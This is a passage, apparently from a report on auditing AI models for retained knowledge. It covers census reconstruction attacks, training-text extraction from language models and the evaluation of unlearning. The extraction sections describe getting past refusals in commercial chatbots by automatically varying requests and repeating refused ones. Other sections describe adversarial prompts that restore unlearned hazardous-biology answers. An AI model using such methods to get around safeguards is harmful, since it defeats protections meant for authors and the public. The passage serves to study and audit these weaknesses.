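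An attacker may not need a unique reconstruction. Steed, Qing and Wu (2024), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Public Statistics to Residents of Subsidized Housing*, combined 2010 census tables with housing department figures on bedrooms to look for subsidised households with more than two people per bedroom, which can be grounds for eviction. In most blocks, they could find a second reconstruction that differed from the first in every record. But in 1,004 of the 10,224 blocks, every possible reconstruction included at least one household over that limit, so each of those blocks must have contained one, unless swapping or errors had distorted the data.

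### Would guessing have done as well?

The Bureau gave its first detailed account of the experiment in a court case in 2021. It reported that 46.48% of the reconstructed records matched a real person on the same block in exact age, sex, race and ethnicity.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that this figure meant little because the Bureau had no null model, or baseline from random guessing.

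They used a simulation to estimate how often matches would occur by chance. They created 10,000 imaginary blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from the national population. Then they drew another 10,000 combinations of age and sex and looked for each one in every block. In 52.6% of cases, somebody on the block matched. For race and ethnicity, they assigned everyone the most common combination on their block, which is right 77.8% of the time because American neighbourhoods are so segregated. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

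One pattern in the Bureau's own results supported the critics. Large blocks had three times the match rate of small ones. Reconstruction should work best on small blocks, where the tables expose individuals, whereas a random guess does best on large blocks, where there are more people it could match. On a block of about 250 people, the size of block where the average American lives, a random age and sex will match somebody 75.8% of the time.

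The Bureau had also repeated the attack after swapping half of all households, and the match rate fell only slightly, from 44.6% to 42.7%. Bureau officials took this as evidence that swapping does not protect people. Ruggles and Van Riper thought it much more plausible that most of the matches occurred by chance, since replacing half the population had made so little difference.

They accepted that reconstruction beat guessing on blocks with fewer than ten people, where it was right just over 20% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing. They attributed its errors partly to the five-year age groups, because a guess at the exact year within a group is right about one time in five. In *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, a reply to a critic of the simulation, Ruggles maintained that an error rate of nearly 80% made the data of little use for identifying anyone. He also quoted the Bureau's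 acting director, who had written that an outside attacker could not confirm the matches. Even so, Ruggles suggested that the Bureau should merge its tiny blocks into larger ones.

Francis, who wrote the Diffix bounty rules, made a related argument in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022). Using a version of the 2010 tables with the Bureau's new noise protection, he guessed people's race and ethnicity from their address alone by naming the largest group on the block. His guesses covered 98% of people and were right 75% of the time. The Bureau's attack was equally accurate but covered only 85% of people, and it also needed their age and sex. If such guesses violated privacy, the new protection had failed. Francis believed they did not, and that the Bureau was therefore measuring the wrong thing.

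The critics were right that 46.48% proved very little. The simulation is flawed, though, because it lets many guesses match the same resident, while the Bureau's team used each record only once. The score also depended heavily on exact age, which the block tables mostly do not contain. In the later paper, 46.6% of reconstructed records agree with the confidential responses on every attribute when age must match exactly, but 91.9% agree when age only has to fall in the right band. So about 85% of the records that failed the stricter test failed only on exact age. The higher figure needs a baseline as well, because the tables directly give the number of people of each sex and age band, and race is often easy to guess.

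### The objection that many reconstructions fit

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that the Bureau had relied on one reconstruction out of a practically infinite number. His example is a census tract, an area made up of many blocks, in Laramie County, Wyoming, where thirteen Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 lived on nine blocks. The tract's tables show that one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29. The block tables show how many of the men lived on each block, but not their exact ages. The ages can be assigned to the men in 13 × 792 × 10 × 3 = 308,880 ways, all consistent with both sets of tables.

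Muralidhar then made ten reconstructions of all 338 men in that age group in the tract and matched each one to an invented file of names. Each reconstruction looked successful on its own, with names for 76% to 81% of the records. But on average, only 16% of the records had the same name in two reconstructions, and no record had the same name in all ten.

Muralidhar's reconstructions vary in the exact year of age, while the Bureau's team measured solution variability with age bands, so his result is compatible with the finding that 97 million people have only one possible record. He notes that exact age is the only thing missing from the block records. If a block has one man aged 25 to 29, an attacker who knows his address can find his record without knowing whether the census lists him as 26 or 28. The tract had 26 blocks like this. Muralidhar's method often failed to name these men because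 the randomly assigned age was wrong, but matching by age band would have named all 26 every time.

His objection still holds where several people share an age band. One of his blocks had ten men in their late twenties, with four different combinations of race and ethnicity, and age bands cannot distinguish one man from another. The strongest evidence against the 2010 tables therefore concerns people who shared their sex and age band with no one else on the block.

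### How the baseline decides the verdict

Abowd and colleagues use what they call leave-one-out reasoning to decide whether the tables exposed someone. They ask what an attacker could have inferred if that person's record had been missing. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as White, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is White and would be just as confident without her record. The guess relies on general knowledge about the county, like the link between smoking and cancer, so it does not count as a leak.

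A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, shows the opposite case. It had 16 residents, 12 Black and 4 White, and only one reconstruction fits its tables. The only man aged 67 to 69 is White, and an attacker who knows his address and age can learn his race from the reconstruction. Without his record, the tables would show no man of that age on the block, and 12 of the 15 remaining residents would be Black, so the attacker's best guess would be wrong. The correct answer is available only because he took part in the census.

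An exact version of this test would mean removing each person in turn and redoing the swapping, the tables and the attack about 300 million times. The team instead used two simpler baselines. One always guesses the most common race and ethnicity on the block. The other guesses at random in proportion to each group's share. The table shows the precision of each method when the attacker uses the commercial file. The last column covers only people in blocks with zero solution variability who don't belong to their block's most common group and are the only person of their sex and age band there.

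| Source of the race and ethnicity | Everyone | Unique people unlike their block's majority |
|---|---|---|
| The confidential responses themselves | 49.4% | 100.0% |
| Reconstruction from the tables | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guessing the block's commonest group | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guessing in proportion to each group | 39.9% | 20.9% |

Over the whole population, the reconstruction did worse than the simplest guess. This does not settle the dispute in the critics' favor, because the measure cannot show whether the tables leaked anything. Even if the Bureau had published everyone's actual answers, the attacker would have scored only 49.4%, just 3.5 points better than guessing, because the commercial file was so often wrong about who lived where.

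Among the 3.4 million most exposed people, about 1% of the population, the reconstruction was nearly as good as the confidential data. With the high-quality file, its precision was 95.2%, and it correctly gave the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million of them. The attack found no match for almost a million, probably because of swapping. Also at risk were 23.8 million people outside the majority on blocks with fewer than 100 residents. For them, the attack was right more than half the time and beat proportional guessing by at least 32.6 percentage points.

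Comparing 95.4% with 3.3% is a little unfair, because a method that always guesses the majority is bound to fail on people outside it. The 20.9% for proportional guessing is a fairer baseline. The 95.4% also probably overstates how accurate a real attacker would be. The team selected these people by their true answers, which an attacker would not have, and an attacker would sometimes be misled by an unusual household that swapping had moved onto the block. Still, a lead of nearly 75 points over proportional guessing is far too large to be explained by chance.

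### The defences the Bureau tested

Abowd and colleagues then applied other protections to the 2010 responses and repeated the attack. One was the method the Bureau used for the 2020 census, which adds random noise to the counts under differential privacy. This method lowered precision for the most exposed group to about 22%, roughly what proportional guessing achieves.

Swapping did much worse. With 5% of households swapped, precision was 98%. With half of them swapped, it was still 76%, and most of the published statistics were far less accurate than with the 2020 method. Heavy swapping reduced the number of people the attacker could match using the commercial file to 485,000 of the 908,000 in the group, from 587,000 in the original attack, but those matches were usually to the right person. Noise also changes the counts by sex and age, so the attacker found only 193,000 matches, and most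 of them led to a wrong answer.

These results also weaken the argument that Ruggles and Van Riper drew from swapping. The average match rate hardly changed when the Bureau swapped half of all households, as they would expect if most matches were luck. But raising the swap rate from 5% to 50% cut precision by about 22 points for the most exposed people. The share of reconstructed records that agreed with the responses on age band and everything else fell from 91.9% with the old tables to 36.6% with the noise-protected ones. Francis had suspected that the Bureau's attack would work about as well on both.

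Steed and colleagues, who were not on the Bureau's team, found the same contrast on simulated households. Swapping hardly reduced the precision of their attack, while noise similar to that of the 2020 method reduced it to their baseline.

The Bureau's team also considered suppression, or withholding figures that might identify someone. The rules from the 1980 census would have blanked out up to 83.8% of the cells in the tables that states use to draw voting districts. Even that would not have proved the tables safe, because the rules did not hide other figures that a reader could use to calculate the missing ones.

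### The 2026 ban on noise

The 2020 method had opponents from the start. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that Republican officials in Alabama sued unsuccessfully to stop it. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by Stephen Miller, President Trump's deputy chief of staff, sued to force the release of new 2020 results. A court ruled that the group had sued too late, and the group filed again.

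On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned what it calls noise infusion from all statistical products of the Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Desfontaines reproduces the main wording of the order in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. The order makes accurate and objective information a primary goal. It makes coarsening, which means giving less detail, for example by rounding or by grouping ages, the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort.

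The order did not name individual techniques. In August the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* explained that the ban covers swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, so the Bureau cannot go back to its 2010 method. The document attributes the change to concern about accuracy and trust, calls the order a positive shift, and does not mention the reconstruction experiment. The Bureau plans to publish a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing its methods for the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of households, by 2029.

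The complaint about accuracy is partly justified. Francis compared the noisy 2010 tables with the originals and found that, on blocks with fewer than ten residents, the count of the largest group was typically off by about 3 people. But the older tables, which used swapping, were not exact either, though people had tended to treat them as the truth. Ballesteros and colleagues found that swapping could also cause large errors in rural areas, and that it biased some analyses of voting in the opposite direction to the 2020 method.

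Most of the objections concern what the Bureau can still publish. Dwork and her co-authors, who set out the brewery example, expect the order to result in less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), by the Association of Public Data Users, argues that noise often gives more accurate figures than rounding does, and reports that even critics of the 2020 method have deep concerns about the order. Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families complains in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) that the order took effect at once, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical experts. At a public session described in The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), audience members objected that the order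 had bypassed peer review.

The 2010 experiment gives a reason to doubt that coarsening alone will be enough. The block tables already grouped most ages into bands, but the team could still prove its reconstruction correct for 97 million people. An agency that publishes exact counts has to publish fewer of them to keep several reconstructions possible. Suppression also reduces what an agency can publish. North Carolina's state budget office explains that hiding one value often means hiding others in different tables, so that nobody can recalculate it (NC OSBM, 2026). According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), Bureau officials conceded in August that the rule will make it impossible to publish some data.

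The order's first effects came on 4 August, when the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the 2025 results of the American Community Survey. On 4 September The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that rely on census data, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the order had directly caused the delay and asked the department to resolve it.

### What carries over to model audits

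An auditor who reports that a model answered 46% of the questions about a removed subject is in the same position as the Bureau in 2021, because the number means little without a reference model's score to compare it with. The reference score serves the same purpose for a whole set of documents as the leave-one-out comparison does for one person.

The average can also hide a leak, even when the auditor has a good baseline. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. General knowledge is enough to answer 950 of them, and a reference model gets 60% of those right. The other 50 depend on details found only in the removed documents, and the reference model gets none of them right, so its overall score is 57%. A model that has kept all 50 details, but is otherwise the same, scores 62%. The two models score 0% and 100% on those 50 questions, but the overall difference of 5 points might look like noise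 or slightly better training. An auditor should therefore separately report results on the questions that the reference model almost never gets right. Ideally, the auditor should select these questions before testing the other model, so that nobody can accuse the auditor of choosing them to suit the result.

The auditor also has to ask whether an attacker would know that an answer was right. Ruggles reasonably objected that a list of mostly wrong records is of little use to someone who cannot tell which are correct. Solution variability answered that objection for 97 million people, because it let the attacker check the reconstruction from public data. An attacker has no comparable proof that a language model's answers are right, because those answers are not exact counts.

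If a model offers 50 possible names for the bell of Varnholt and one of them is Odile, the correct name, an auditor with an answer key may record a success, even though a stranger would learn very little from the list. The list becomes much more useful if the stranger can climb the tower and read the name on the bell's rim. For dangerous knowledge, the auditor should report how many wrong answers came with each right one, and whether someone without the key could tell them apart, for instance by checking a textbook or running a cheap test.

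## Extracting memorised text from language models

When a language model produces a long passage that matches a real document word for word, the match is almost as conclusive as the proof an attacker could draw from the census tables, because it is very unlikely to happen by luck. Researchers therefore try to get training text out of models. Much of their recent work concerns novels, because authors are suing AI companies over copyright. This work gives a good idea of how much stored text a test can miss.

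### The standard test

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes extraction from memorisation. A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. People can extract only passages that the model has memorised, and they may fail to extract some of those. Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, also worked on several of the studies described below.

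In the usual test, the tester takes 100 tokens from a document in the training data, gives the model the first 50 (about 37 words), and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. For a guidebook to Varnholt, the fictional town with the bell, the tester would type in half a paragraph about the clock tower and see whether the model produced the other half.

The passage has to be long because short phrases are easy to guess. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, it would produce 50 correct tokens in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Text outside a model's training data is rarely that predictable.

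In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some people's names and phone numbers. The standard test finds little in chat models, because developers train them to answer users instead of continuing a text. But in 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and produce training text about 150 times as often as in normal use.

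Nasr's team counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection, which probably resembled the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest match was just over 4,000 characters. Chat training had made the text harder to extract but had not removed it from the weights. An auditor who had tested ChatGPT only in normal use would have badly underestimated how much text it had memorised.

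### Why a single attempt can miss stored text

The standard test usually makes one attempt per passage with greedy decoding, which outputs the most probable token at each step. This gives the same result every time, but one near-tie can make the attempt fail. Suppose a model gives the correct token a 99% chance at every step of a 50-token passage except one, where it gives the correct token 45% and a wrong one 55%. Greedy decoding will pick the wrong token every time. But chatbots normally choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and a model sampled this way will produce the whole passage more than a quarter of the time.

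Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. With greedy decoding, Meta's Llama 1 13B continued a passage in slightly different words from the novel's, so the standard test counted the passage as not extracted. Yet the model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text.

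Jamie Hayes and colleagues had proposed measuring this chance directly, a method they called probabilistic extraction. If a passage appears with probability p in each sample, and the samples are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a model given the opening words of a passage has a 0.05% chance (p = 0.0005) of producing the rest in one sample. An auditor who samples once will almost certainly miss it. The chance of seeing the passage at least once rises to 39% with 1,000 samples and about 99% with 10,000. If a million users typed in the same opening words, about 500 of them would receive the passage.

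An auditor who has the weights can compute the probability p that the model generates a passage without sampling, by running the true passage through the model and multiplying the probabilities it gives each token. Someone who can only exchange text with the model has to sample. For a passage with p = 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and for p = 0.0005 it takes about 6,000.

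Requiring an exact match also misses some memorised text. In the *Gatsby* example, two other continuations differed from the novel by only a few tokens, and counting them raises the chance of extraction from 14.3% to 35.8%. Cooper and colleagues tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia articles and could extract 1.42% of passages exactly and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. Some passages in their experiments had no chance of appearing exactly but more than an 85% chance of appearing with small changes.

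### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the book studies. It tested 14 models whose weights are public on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Half were a random sample. The researchers picked the other half, which included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

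For each book, they took a 100-token passage, calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half when given the first, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the test. A short novel such as *Gatsby* needs about 27,000 of these tests. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on Books3, could complete only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole collection. But it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and the extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. When the team prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first chapter, it generated almost the entire Harry Potter book. An average across the collection would have missed these books, just as the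 census averages missed the people whom the tables exposed most.

Models of similar size differed greatly in how much text could be extracted from them. Passages extracted from Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek's 67B model. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, was below 0.4% in every model. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model has memorised a text just because another model has.

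The length of the prompt also mattered. Llama 3.1 70B could complete passages covering about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens of the novel, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800, so the standard 50-token test alone would have missed most of what the model had stored.

To rule out luck, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates using Microsoft's Phi 4, which should not have been able to memorise the book because it had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 completed passages in only four small areas, which contained famous quotations that appear all over the internet, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction can therefore show that a model was trained on some text without showing which document the text came from.

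The team also tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training had ended. For the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the models had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of producing each passage, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The 0.1% threshold is a trillion times higher, so luck cannot explain the books that passed it. The threshold is also so strict that the study almost certainly undercounts what the models had memorised.

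### Books in commercial systems

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the safeguards on four commercial models prevented this kind of copying. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If it continued correctly, they kept asking for more until it refused or reached the end, or until they had used up the allowed number of requests.

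Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team automatically varied the request until one version worked. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the continuation stage.

| Model | Attempts needed to get past the first refusal | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
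|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The team recovered more than 94% of four books from Claude, two of them still in copyright. But they chose most of the 13 books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them, and even so, most runs recovered no more than 10% of a book. They also used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised.

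The share recovered counts only passages of at least 100 words that match the book almost exactly and appear in the same order. The team also tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of them could continue its opening. But all four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3 and that the companies could easily have included in their training data. Failing the test therefore does not show that a model never saw the book.

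GPT-4.1's score of 4% shows that a low score can be misleading. The model recited the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and then refused to continue. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text from the books when they started again at the beginning of each chapter and repeated requests that the model had refused. Some failed requests worked after a delay, with the same wording. The 4% score therefore reflects when the model began refusing more than how much of the book it contained.

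### Short matches and leaked answers

A looser test finds more text, but some of the matches may be false positives. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels, then gave them summaries of passages from other authors' books. They generated 100 versions of each passage and counted every word of the book that fell within a matching run of five or more words. On this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

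Cooper argues that the measure is invalid. A phrase like "two cups on the table" can easily appear by chance, particularly when the models generate about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The summaries also revealed the characters, the events and their order. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a night-time walk to the marsh, a good writer might well produce "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having read the book. Liu's team removed runs of five words that appeared in the prompt, but this does not catch a sentence built from words scattered through the prompt.

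One of the study's controls supports this criticism. After fine-tuning on artificial stories, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, though its longest exact match was only 18 words.

Cooper also objected that the study did not report how long the matches were. A version of the paper that does report the lengths partly supports the criticism. When the models had been fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and fewer than 6% were in runs of 50 or more, so most of the headline figure would fail the usual standard. But some matches were too long for luck or a summary to explain. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of over 50 words, and the longest passage any of the three models produced in one go exceeded 460 words.

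Liu and colleagues also measured chance matches by comparing the books with unrelated books and with text generated for those other books. This comparison does not show how much the summaries revealed, because a summary of another book contains the wrong names and events. A better control would run the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models were trained.

Their results for Llama 3.1 405B are more relevant to claims that a model lacks knowledge. Meta released versions from before and after instruction training, so the team could test both on the same books. The earlier version scored up to 92% and reproduced as many as 2,680 words in a row. The instruction-trained version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised its scores to between 50% and 80%. These percentages come from the disputed measure, but a drop and recovery this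 large suggest that instruction training suppressed much of the text without removing it.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, replace fixed rules about length with a comparison. The auditor runs the same test on passages that the model may have memorised and on similar passages that it cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written before and after training ended. The scores on the unseen passages show how well the model does by prediction alone.

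A suspected passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher than nearly all the unseen ones. With 99 unseen passages, for example, the auditor might require it to beat every one. An unseen passage would do that by luck at most one time in 100, which gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. A reference model serves a similar purpose by scoring the same text with a different model. Comparing passages under a single model is useful when retraining would cost too much, but it works only if the suspected and unseen passages are alike except for whether they were in the training data.

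The comparison shows why short matches are unreliable. OLMo 2 32B correctly completed the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data and for about 1.8% of passages it was not trained on. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

The method can also detect memorised text that nobody could realistically extract by prompting. For 50-token completions from books, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21. A passage with a probability of 10^−20 would therefore count as memorised, although someone drawing a billion samples a second would typically wait more than 3,000 years to see it. An auditor can find such text if the developer lets them calculate probabilities from the weights. But Cooper and colleagues stress that the model may still contain a passage that fails their test, in a form that the chosen prompt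 does not elicit.

### Measuring how much the prompt supplied

In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed another way to separate stored text from text supplied by the prompt. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, give the definition of their adversarial compression ratio:

ratio = length of the text ÷ length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly.

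Both lengths are in tokens, and the model uses greedy decoding. Suppose a sentence in the Varnholt guidebook has 30 tokens. A prompt that asks the model to repeat the sentence must contain all 30 tokens plus the request, so the ratio for that prompt is below 1. If a six-token prompt is enough to produce the sentence, the ratio is at least 5. A prompt that short can contain little of the sentence, so the model must have supplied most of it.

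Feng and colleagues use the same idea to question an attack on a model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology. An automatically optimised 100-token prompt raised the model's score on the WMDP questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token can carry about 15 bits of information, so the prompt could carry roughly 1,500 bits. Choosing among four options takes two bits, so the answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions would take about 1,430 bits, which could in principle fit in the prompt.

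That calculation does not show that the prompt contained the answers, and the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions. To test whether leakage was possible, Feng's team trained a small Llama model on the test and optimised a prompt on that model. When they added this prompt to the questions for the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried some information about the answers, but it may also have helped the model use what it already knew.

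A ratio above 1 does not prove memorisation either, because a language model can predict much of an ordinary sentence. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and found a prompt shorter than the line. They also found a prompt shorter than a remark of similar length by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, nearly three years after the model's release. An auditor should therefore compare the ratio with those for similar sentences that the model has never seen.

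With that precaution, the ratio can expose failed unlearning. When Schwarzschild's team applied it to a model whose developers had tried to remove the Harry Potter books, the ratios for Harry Potter text had not changed. A low ratio is much weaker evidence that unlearning succeeded. The search may have missed the shortest prompt that works, so Feng and colleagues treat a negative result as inconclusive.

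### Estimating what the search missed

Even a long search will probably leave some memorised passages unfound. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest after seeing only some of them. They count the species seen just once. The more of these there are, the more species the survey is likely to have missed.

Suppose an auditor draws random outputs from a model and finds memorised text 2,000 times. These finds include 800 different passages, 400 of which appeared only once. A formula developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next find will be a passage not seen before by dividing the number of passages seen once by the total number of finds, which gives 400 ÷ 2,000, or 20%.

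The statistician Anne Chao's formula gives a minimum for the number of passages still unfound. It squares the number seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice:

400² ÷ (2 × 160) = 500.

The auditor has found 800 passages and should expect the model to contain at least 1,300. The true number could be much higher, because some passages may be so rare that they barely affect the counts.

The estimate assumes that the auditor draws all the samples independently and in the same way. The auditor must also recognise memorised text, usually by comparing outputs with a large collection of documents, and count near-copies of a passage as one passage.

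Most importantly, the formulas cover only passages that the chosen method could eventually find. If an auditor tested GPT-4.1 on *Harry Potter* and always started from the book's first line, parts of the first chapter would appear again and again, and few passages would appear only once. The formulas would then suggest that almost nothing remained to be found, even though starting from later chapters could extract more text. If a safeguard blocks all text on a dangerous subject, the estimate for that subject will be zero whatever the weights contain.

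### Memorised text and knowledge

All these methods test for particular wording, but someone planning an attack needs the information, however the model phrases it. In the test on *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0%. Yet in the text it wrote, the young knight Ser Waymar fights the Others, pale figures with swords as thin as ice, much as he does in the novel. Ahmed and colleagues rightly did not count this as extraction, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from a few examples. But a reader would still learn a good deal about the story from GPT-4.1's text. Similarly, a model could explain every step of a dangerous procedure in its own words and score zero on a test for copied text.

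A model can also learn a fact from many documents that word it differently, without storing a long passage from any of them. This may be why VaultGemma could answer some general-knowledge questions even though its developers detected no memorised text.

Some facts are also too short for these tests. A test that requires 50 matching tokens will never count the bell's name, Odile, even if the model gives it every time someone asks. The length rule prevents false positives, but it guarantees a false negative for any fact that fits into a few words, and the most important detail about a weapon might be a single number.

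An auditor who extracts a long passage from a hazardous document has disproved the claim that the model lacks that knowledge, whichever copy the model learned it from. If the model recites nothing, the auditor still has to test whether it can answer questions about the subject.

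## Questioning a model after unlearning

A model that cannot reproduce a document may still retain the facts in it. Researchers usually check this by asking the model questions about the subject before and after unlearning. If the score drops sharply, it can be hard to tell whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only stopped the model from giving the answers.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues developed RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) alongside the WMDP questions, and many later studies test it. When a language model reads a text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text while keeping its activations for other text as they were.

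The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and picks one layer. Let h(x) be that layer's activations for a text x in the model under training, and h₀(x) the activations in the frozen copy. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

The double bars measure the distance between two sets of activations. In the first part, u is a random direction and c sets how far to go along it, so training pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point. The second part grows when the activations for other text drift away from the original model's, and α sets how heavily that counts. In an early version of the paper, Li and colleagues called the method CUT and calculated the direction by comparing the activations for prompts that described the model as a novice and as an expert in the subject.

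For biology, the hazardous text came from research papers and the other text from Wikipedia. The team changed only the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. If a developer used RMU on text about the bell of Varnholt, the model would scramble that text partway through, and the later layers could do little with it. The name Odile might be lost, but the method does not guarantee this, because the training does not search for the name and delete it.

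*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and describes several alternatives. Some methods work on the text the model produces. NPO (negative preference optimization), for example, makes the model less likely to produce the answers in the forget set, and SimNPO is a simpler version of it. Other methods change the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. ELM (erasure of language memory) lowers the probabilities of words that suggest expertise.

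### What a score near 25% can mean

For each WMDP question, Li and colleagues took the letter the model rated most probable, out of A, B, C and D, as its answer. After unlearning with the early version of the method, the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A larger model, Yi-34B, fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on biology and from 72.9% to 69.0% on MMLU.

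A score of 29.3% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it does not rule out some knowledge. A model that could reliably answer 5.7% of the questions and guessed the rest would get the same score. On a test of 1,273 questions, 5.7% is about 73 questions.

Even a score of exactly 25% does not establish that a model lacks the knowledge. This way of scoring always produces a letter, including when the model would have refused to answer or written nonsense. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) therefore also looked at what the models wrote. They counted an answer as valid only if it began with one of the four letters, and scored invalid answers at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

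Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were valid, and about 40% of those were correct. With the invalid answers credited at 25%, its overall score was roughly 30%. The ELM model also scored about 30%, but 90% of its answers were valid. The RMU model may have known more than its score suggested, though it may also have given valid answers mainly to the easier questions.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found more varied behaviour. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, a model unlearned with RMU invented a description of the drug, while one unlearned with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. A model trained to reply "I don't know" refused many questions but still did well on the multiple-choice test, so it had kept much of the knowledge.

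They also added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions. Some badly damaged models chose it often, but they were responding to its position on the list, not admitting ignorance. When the team replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, those models chose that just as readily. When the team shuffled the options, the models picked the extra one about as often as they would by chance.

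The results in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027; first released August 2026) show another sign of damage. The researchers applied five unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. In one test, they asked 100 harmless biology questions, each preceded by worked examples. The original Llama model got all 100 right. Four of its five unlearned versions got exactly 25 right, and did so again with a different set of examples.

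A model that guesses at random will get exactly 25 out of 100 only about 9% of the time, so eight such results in a row are very unlikely to be luck. The models were probably giving the same letter every time. A model that does this would score about 25% on any four-option test, whatever it had once learned.

A reference model would probably score somewhat above 25%, so the auditor should compare the unlearned model with that score instead of with chance.

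### Asking in other ways

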